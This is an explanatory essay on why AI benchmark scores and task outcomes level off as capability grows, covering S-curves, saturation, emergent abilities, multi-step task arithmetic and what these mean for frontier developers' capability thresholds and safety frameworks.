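# When does extra AI capability stop changing task outcomes, and what does that mean for dangerous-capability thresholds?

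## Capability, outcomes and thresholds

Companies that build large AI models test how capable each new model is, and the leading ones have promised stronger protective measures once a model reaches a stated level. How much these promises achieve depends on how extra capability affects outcomes. It stops changing them early on some tasks, but on others it has kept improving them for as long as anyone has measured.

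In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), extra capability stops changing the outcome once both players make no mistakes, because every game is then a draw. The board game Hex, in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces, also has a ceiling, but it is much higher and depends on the size of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 game-playing programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured them against perfect play. On every board, as the computing power spent on training increased, skill stayed flat at first, then rose steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. Each increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven, so the largest board needed roughly a hundred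 thousand times as much as the smallest.

Some tasks leave more room for improvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The hardware must limit the speedup at some point, but there was still a lot to gain after Claude Opus 4 had come close to the skilled researcher's result.

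### From training to harm

There are several stages between building a model and responding to its dangers: training resources, capability, task success rate, outcome, harm, and policy response. Growth may level off at one stage while continuing at the next, so it helps to consider them separately.

Training resources are computing power, data and research on better methods. Developers use them to produce capability, which here means what a model can do when prompted well and given suitable tools. They infer capability from tests because it can't be observed directly. Test results are usually reported as a task success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that the model completes correctly. This rate changes with capability only within the range of difficulty that the task covers. A model that can barely manage every item and a far more capable model both score 100 percent.

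An outcome is what changes in the world when somebody uses the model, such as a correct diagnosis, a finished product or a break-in to a company's network. A model that succeeds at its part of a job produces an outcome only if the rest of the job gets done too, often by people. Researchers use *uplift* to mean the difference between what people achieve with a model and what the same people achieve without it.

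Whether a harmful use becomes widespread harm depends on how many people attempt it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by each success. Suppose a better model raises P from 0.90 to 0.99. Expected harm goes up by a tenth. Suppose the same model also makes attacks so cheap that ten times as many people try. Now harm goes up elevenfold, and nearly all of the increase comes from a quantity that no test of the model's success rate would pick up. A success rate close to its maximum is therefore weak evidence that harm has levelled off.

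Safeguards such as misuse filters, limits on access and protection against theft also act at this link, reducing the risk from a capable model. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of access with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet, lower for a model with restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and modify. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add other factors, including the skill and willingness of malicious users and how well society has prepared. This is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the relation between capability and societal risk as highly dependent on context.

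The last link is what developers and governments do about the harm they expect. They can't wait to measure the harm, so they have to base their rules on something earlier in the chain. Koessler and colleagues compare three options. Computing power is easy to measure but far from harm in the chain. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a first filter, classifying general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Capability is closer to harm but harder to measure. A *risk threshold* is the closest, because it directly states the acceptable probability and size of harm, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the acceptable risk first, working out which capabilities would exceed it, and then using those capabilities to trigger decisions.

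### Why extra capability can seem to stop mattering

People say that capability has saturated when a better model brings no better result. This can mean that further capability no longer raises a score or that it no longer raises an outcome, and one can happen without the other. Results can level off for at least three different reasons.

One reason a score can stop rising is that the test has run out of hard questions. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit scores to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, went from about 20 percent to saturation in fifteen months. The models kept improving after the scores levelled off. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry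 body, therefore recommends benchmarks that still separate better models from worse ones, and describes how developers write harder versions when the old ones no longer do.

A flat line can also mean that the task has a best possible result, such as perfect play at noughts and crosses or a correct diagnosis. A more capable model can't improve on a diagnosis that is already correct, and harder questions would not change this. But the limit applies to the particular task, not the whole field. In Hex, extra skill became an advantage again on a bigger board, and a model that already fixes every bug on a list may still be able to get much better at designing the software.

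The remaining possibility is a *bottleneck*, a step the model can't help with that limits the outcome however good the model becomes. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei proposes asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world (such as how fast cells grow), missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects many of these limits to ease over time because a clever enough system could, for instance, develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. A plateau caused by a bottleneck may therefore last for years and then end.

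Software security already has an example of this. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to patching them. A model that found twice as many flaws would not make anyone twice as safe until patching caught up. This bottleneck limits only defenders, because an attacker with the same list doesn't need to patch anything.

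Writing harder questions can show whether a test has become too easy to tell models apart. Bottlenecks are harder to find, but researchers can look for them even before the model exists. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model. One group of participants can consult the expert by text chat while they work, and a control group can't. The comparison indicates which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. If people still fail at a step with an expert's advice, a model that only equals the expert probably won't get them past it either.

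### Four shapes of risk

With safeguards held fixed, a graph of the risk of harm against capability could take any of four shapes.

Risk could rise in a step, staying low and nearly flat across many generations of models and then increasing sharply over a narrow range of capability. The Carnegie Endowment's paper gives a reason to expect this for biological and chemical weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could fully replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone determined enough to use it. If half-good advice is nearly useless, the risk would rise sharply with a small gain in capability.

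The relationship between capability and outcomes could be an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and flattens near a maximum, much as skill does in Hex. A step is an S-curve with a very short middle. The length of the middle matters in practice because a developer that releases a new model every few months could pass through a short one in a single release.

In a steady climb, each gain in capability adds about as much risk as the last. Fraud might work like this, with slightly better models writing slightly more convincing messages to a few more people.

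In a plateau, risk rises at first, but a bottleneck stops it well short of the worst case. In the weapons example, the Carnegie Endowment's paper allows that tight enough controls on key materials and DNA synthesis could make the weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The shape therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, since the same models, improving at the same rate, could produce a step where controls are loose and a plateau where they are strict.

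Before the rise begins, a step and an S-curve look the same on a graph, and both look like a risk that will stay small. The shape also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Jones's results rise steadily with each *tenfold* increase in computing power, but plotted against computing power itself, they would show sharply diminishing returns. Anyone who says that a risk jumps or levels off needs to say what they are measuring it against.

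### A step in risk is not a capability threshold

A step in risk exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. A *capability threshold* is a level of capability, chosen by policy writers, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The two may coincide, and policy writers who knew where a step lay would probably set the threshold just below it. But they can also set a threshold where there is no step in risk.

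Speed limits draw a sharp line through a risk that rises gradually. The chance of a fatal crash does not jump between 49 and 51 kilometres an hour, but drivers and police need a number, and a reasonable one saves lives. Koessler and colleagues collect similar lines from other industries. US aviation rules set the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million, although the danger from a reactor does not change abruptly at either figure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, likewise counts a risk as catastrophic when it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, even though an incident that harms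 49 people is almost as bad as one that harms 51.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic definition in which a capability threshold signals both "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" and a need for better safeguards. The definition combines a factual claim about risk, which could be wrong, with a commitment to strengthen safeguards, which binds the company whether or not the claim is right.

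Companies choose their own thresholds, so the thresholds differ. In the policy versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, a model could reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattack without reaching Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattack. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

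Whether a threshold has been crossed can be a matter of judgement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two Anthropic documents from November. In the safety documentation for the model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it believed, though it was uncertain, that the model had not met the threshold for AI-assisted research, which is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A day later, with no measured jump in risk in between, Anthropic announced in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the same threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

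### If-then commitments

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, this promise is attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can agree on it. People who expect danger soon get safeguards soon, while people who never expect it have agreed to little more than some testing.

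Anthropic (2023) issued its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as one trained only to play chess. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Each level required tighter security for the stored model and stricter conditions for its use. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and to define Level 4 before it first trained a Level 3 model. The policy also allowed a model's level to fall if society's defences improved, which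 implies that risk depends on more than capability.

The Carnegie Endowment's worked example shows how many choices go into one such promise. Its trigger, or tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Changing any of those figures would move the tripwire. The "then" half requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

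Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because that would mean building the weapon. Developers mostly use *rule-out tests*, which are so much easier than the dangerous task that failing one shows the model can't do the task, while passing one proves little. For example, a model that can't answer questions about biology can't replace a biologist. Because the tests are easier, a framework can require safeguards when a model comes near the tripwire, before it gets there. According to the same paper, the method suits some dangers better than others. Risks that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and monitoring them and responding may work better than making commitments in advance.

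OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Nine of twelve published policies contained capability thresholds, according to a count by the testing organisation METR that Anterola and colleagues cite.

When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had already switched on its Level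 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The third version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also adds public, non-binding safety goals and has the company grade its own progress towards them.

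## Why success rates flatten as models improve

When researchers plot how often successive models succeed at one task, they usually get an S-curve. The curve flattens near the top even if capability keeps growing steadily, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent and each improvement has fewer failures left to fix.

### The curve for a single task

This flattening is easiest to explain using odds, the ratio of successes to failures. In Jones's Hex experiments, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three, or odds of two to one. If each further doubling of computing power also doubled the odds, a program with four times its opponent's computing power would win 80 percent of its games, one with eight times would win 89 percent, and one with sixteen times would win 94 percent. The win rate would rise by less with each doubling, even though the odds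 grew by the same factor.

The standard model of test performance makes the same assumption about capability. Let c be the capability of a model and d the difficulty of a task, on a common scale, so that the model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the odds are exp(a(c − d)), where a sets how steeply they rise. The success rate p is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which gives

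p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

With a = 1, each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Four one-unit gains raise a model's success rate from 50 percent to 73, 88, 95 and then 98 percent. The first gain adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds 3.

Differentiating the formula gives the gain in success per unit of capability at any point on the curve:

a × p × (1 − p)

The success rate rises fastest with capability when it is at 50 percent. A model near zero rarely comes close enough to success for a small improvement to change the outcome, and a model near 100 percent has almost no failures left. With a = 1, the success rate rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of capability when it is at 50 percent, 9 points at 90 percent, and 1 point at 99 percent.

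The same four gains look different when measured by the failure rate, which drops from 50 percent to 27, 12, 5 and 2. Each of the last three gains removes more than half of the remaining failures. Someone who has to clean up after every mistake would notice the gain from 95 to 98 percent success, and it matters even more in long jobs where one failed step spoils the rest.

### Floors, ceilings and whole benchmarks

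Scores on real tests seldom run all the way from 0 to 100 percent. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. At the other end, a perfect model loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong. If g is the floor and u the ceiling, the expected score is

g + (u − g) × p

With a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 95 percent, a model at the midpoint of the curve scores 60 percent, and every gain in capability moves the score only 70 percent as far as it would on a curve from 0 to 100 percent. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the floor can also be above chance, because some wrong options are obviously wrong. Ceilings below 100 percent also occur in practice. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's finding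 that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, had tests that reject working solutions.

A benchmark's score is the average of many such curves, one for each question, so how quickly it flattens depends heavily on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose every question on two benchmarks has a = 1. On the narrow benchmark, every question has difficulty 4. On the wide one, a third of the questions have difficulty 0, a third have 4 and a third have 8. A model with capability 4 scores 50 percent on both. A model with capability 8 scores 98 percent on the narrow benchmark and 83 percent on the wide one. Another 4-point gain in capability, from 8 to 12, adds less than 2 percentage points to the narrow benchmark's score and about 17 to the wide one's.

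Averaging over many tasks also smooths out sudden jumps on individual ones. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gave five models twelve hours on each of 134 demanding tasks and tracked each model's best score so far. It therefore shows how scores change as the same model works for longer, rather than as models improve. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped. When one model tried to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, and the biggest jump came in the fifth hour. But when averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's scores followed an S-curve against the logarithm of working time almost perfectly.

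The Seed team's explanation for the S-shape is that the solved parts of a task help a model solve the rest. If so, progress depends on the solved share multiplied by the unsolved share, or x(1 − x), the same product that appears in the capability formula. This is plausible, but the data support the S-shape much better than they support any particular equation for it. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted nearly as well as the team's, with a typical error of about 0.40 points on a 100-point scale compared with 0.39. A straight line fitted clearly worse, with an error of 0.72.

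### One scale for models and tasks

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, infers both capability (c) and difficulty (d) from a table showing who answered which question correctly. A computer adjusts the capability of every model and the difficulty of every question until the formula reproduces the table as closely as possible. Questions that only strong models answer correctly get a high difficulty, and models that answer them correctly get a high capability. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the same steepness for all questions. Fuller versions also estimate each question's steepness and guessing floor.

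The formula uses only the gap between capability c and difficulty d, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. Zhou and colleagues note that some specialists argue any stretching of the scale that keeps the order would be equally valid. If they are right, a straight line on such a scale doesn't prove that capability itself is growing steadily. The estimates also depend on which models and questions are in the table, so adding a new generation of models can change the results for older ones.

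The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies this method to whole benchmarks, giving each one a difficulty and a steepness. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). The best score among models without such reasoning rose by 6 points a year. The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks go flat if some of its benchmarks are still hard, but its scores become less certain when few are. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162, with a 90 percent range of 159 to 166, which overlaps with the ranges of several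 rivals.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For each model, it fits an S-curve that relates the success rate to the logarithm of that time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. Time horizons have no upper limit, but locating the 50 percent point requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR can run out of them. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

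Zhou and colleagues instead based their scales on how few people could answer a question correctly. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and had GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. With each level, people who can answer correctly become roughly ten times rarer. At level 4, a group needs about ten thousand people to have a 95 percent chance that at least one of them would answer correctly. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

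On this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62 percent of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the score to below 40 percent but leave the ability at 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90 percent on easy reasoning tests and below 15 percent on hard ones.

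### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell apart. If the scores are that close but far from the ceiling, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may score much higher. They measure how close the scores are with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty they expect from a test of that size. The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 when their scores are far apart.

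Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did this, too few to settle whether secrecy helps.

The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated well below the ceiling. Larger tests do separate models better, but the index's formula guarantees much of the study's finding that they saturate less. With scores around 90 percent, a three-point gap between the first and fifth model gives an index of about 0.9 on a test of 400 questions and about 0.6 on a test of 10,000.

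### Returns to size and training

Zhou and colleagues measured ability on 18 scales that have no maximum score, and still found diminishing returns to model size. In both model families they compared, Meta's Llama and a set of smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reason, the largest model had little more ability than the second-largest on nearly all of the scales. The second-largest Llama model, with 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 65 percent of all questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, answered 68 percent.

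This evidence concerns the effect of size in models from 2024 and early 2025, and other kinds of improvement helped more. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 75 percent of the same questions correctly, more than a Llama model over twelve times its size.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for similar limits on a much larger scale. To find out what score a developer can expect from a given amount of training computation, they combined existing results for about 5,000 models with their own tests of more than 2,000 others, using six benchmarks. For each amount of computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed, then fitted an S-curve to those scores. They also checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still fit models from the next.

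The curve held for newer models on four of the six benchmarks, with an error of less than two percentage points in the share of those models that stayed below it. New training methods had hardly raised the scores achievable with a given amount of computation. Mathematics was the big exception. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the near-best score on a set of hard competition problems rose from 3 percent for the earliest models in the data to 94 percent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies heavily on knowledge, the near-best score at that size rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear lead.

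One likely reason is that facts take up room in a model, while skill at mathematics depends more on how developers train it. After initial training on text, models already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, where later training produced most of the improvement. The study covers mainly models whose weights are public. The score limits it reports apply to the training methods of the time and to a fixed amount of computation, so a developer who uses more can still reach higher scores.

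### Returns to thinking longer

A model can also do better on a test if it gets more computing power while answering. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models far larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than testers normally allow. The models could submit any number of answers, and the best one counted. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct.

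| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
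| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and about 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence of a limit, since the extended budget was less than double the usual one. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off within the usual budget, but without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

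Feedback accounted for much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam. Models that were told whether each answer was correct gained 15.5 points, while the others gained 8.3. Nobody can give a model that feedback when the answer is unknown, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for such questions.

Newer models can keep improving on a task even when more thinking time no longer raises scores. On HealthBench, newer models did well on somewhat more tasks than older ones, although extra tokens helped none of them much. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving as their token budgets grew. A tester who keeps the old budget will therefore underestimate the newer models, and progress between generations may appear to flatten when it hasn't. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets for this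 reason.

### Saturated tests and unfinished work

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went through almost the entire S-curve in about fourteen months. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

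The same model did far worse at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.5 percent for the best agent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

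These scores lie on very different parts of the curve. If each benchmark behaved like a single task with a = 1, one more unit of capability would raise the Remote Labor Index score from 41.3 percent to about 66 percent, and the Tier 4 score from 97.6 percent to about 99 percent. Real benchmarks include tasks of varying difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, anyone who followed only Tier 4 would expect the next model to make little difference, even though the Remote Labor Index was entering the range where scores tend to rise fastest.

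Even an index that combines many benchmarks can miss differences that matter at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks, 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2.

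One number can't describe every way in which models differ. Zhang and colleagues needed three components to account for about 95 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and only one of them rose clearly with training computation. Two models can match on that main component and still differ in the others, or in skills that the benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI found that, in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Its tasks came from a single organisation, so the 17-point gap may not carry over to other workplaces. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so there is still room to improve on Claude Fable 5.2.

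## Why some abilities appear suddenly

An S-curve begins with a long flat stretch in which better models seem to do no better at a task, so the rise that follows can look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such jumps happen inside the models or come from the way people score the models, and there is now good evidence of both.

### Abilities that small models lacked

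*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and gives dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump with about five times as much computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

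Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and more computation. GPT-3's flat scores gave no sign that more computation would be enough.

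### Jumps made by scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single token right, p, rises smoothly as models grow. If an L-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, the expected score is about p to the power L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The average number of wrong tokens falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

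"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps depend on how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores on the longer answers jumped when only exact answers counted. Scoring the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, which a short test would miss. The gaps between models also made the rise look sharper, since the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

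Many claimed emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of those claims relied on one of two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exact match or for picking the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. They also made image models appear to improve suddenly by counting only results better than a chosen cutoff.

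Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors said more cautiously that some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages and that real ones could still exist.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that could be partly right.

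### Thresholds in pretraining loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. They compared the scores with each model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text before any later training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

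On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold still appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability models gave to the right option. The Brier score improved before loss reached that level, but a model that is only guessing can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident.

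This is evidence that scores can stay flat for a stretch even when partial credit is given. It is weaker evidence of a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold. The 2.2 figure also depends on the training text and how the models divide it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

### Chance in training

Most studies train only one model of each size, which can make gradual progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying the random starting point, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could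 see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next size up happened to succeed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. It examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of a model. This happened at a different point in each run, and larger models tended to learn the task earlier.

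The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the missing ability. These jumps are real changes in the models, though the models were tiny and the tasks simple. A broad skill probably depends on many such patterns, learned at different times, so it could still improve smoothly on average. It would improve less smoothly if the task needed all of them at once.

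### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose a job has n steps and every one must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model can't recover from an error, the whole job succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Raising p from 95.3 to 98.2 percent adds about three correct answers to a 100-question test, which could easily be luck. But it raises the success rate on a 20-step job from about 38 percent to about 70 percent. The table applies the single-task S-curve formula, with a = 1, to each step. The last column assumes that a check catches every failed step and the model retries it once.

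| Capability minus step difficulty | One step | 20-step job | 20-step job, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 38% | 96% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Without retries, success on a 20-step job rises fastest when success on a single step has almost stopped improving. Requiring many steps delays the rise more than it steepens it. Going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 4.4 units of capability for one step and 3.1 for the 20-step job. A 100-step job also takes about 3.1 units, but its rise starts at a higher level of capability.

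Retries make the success rate rise at a lower level of capability, and more steeply. With one retry per step, the job goes from 10 to 90 percent success in 1.8 units. Improving from 95.3 to 98.2 percent per step, which added 32 points without retries, now adds only about 4, because the job already succeeds 96 percent of the time at the lower rate. Repeating the whole job helps less than retrying each step. Two full attempts would raise success from 38 to 62 percent at the lower per-step rate and from 70 to 91 percent at the higher one, provided that someone can recognise a failure and the failure does no damage.

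Voting can replace the reliable check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a model answers each step several times, and the first answer to lead by a set number of votes wins. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one nine times in ten. A lead of five votes then gives about a 98 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without error, and a lead of eight gives about the same chance for a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This relies on independent errors. If the model makes the same mistake on a step most of the time, the vote will favor the wrong answer.

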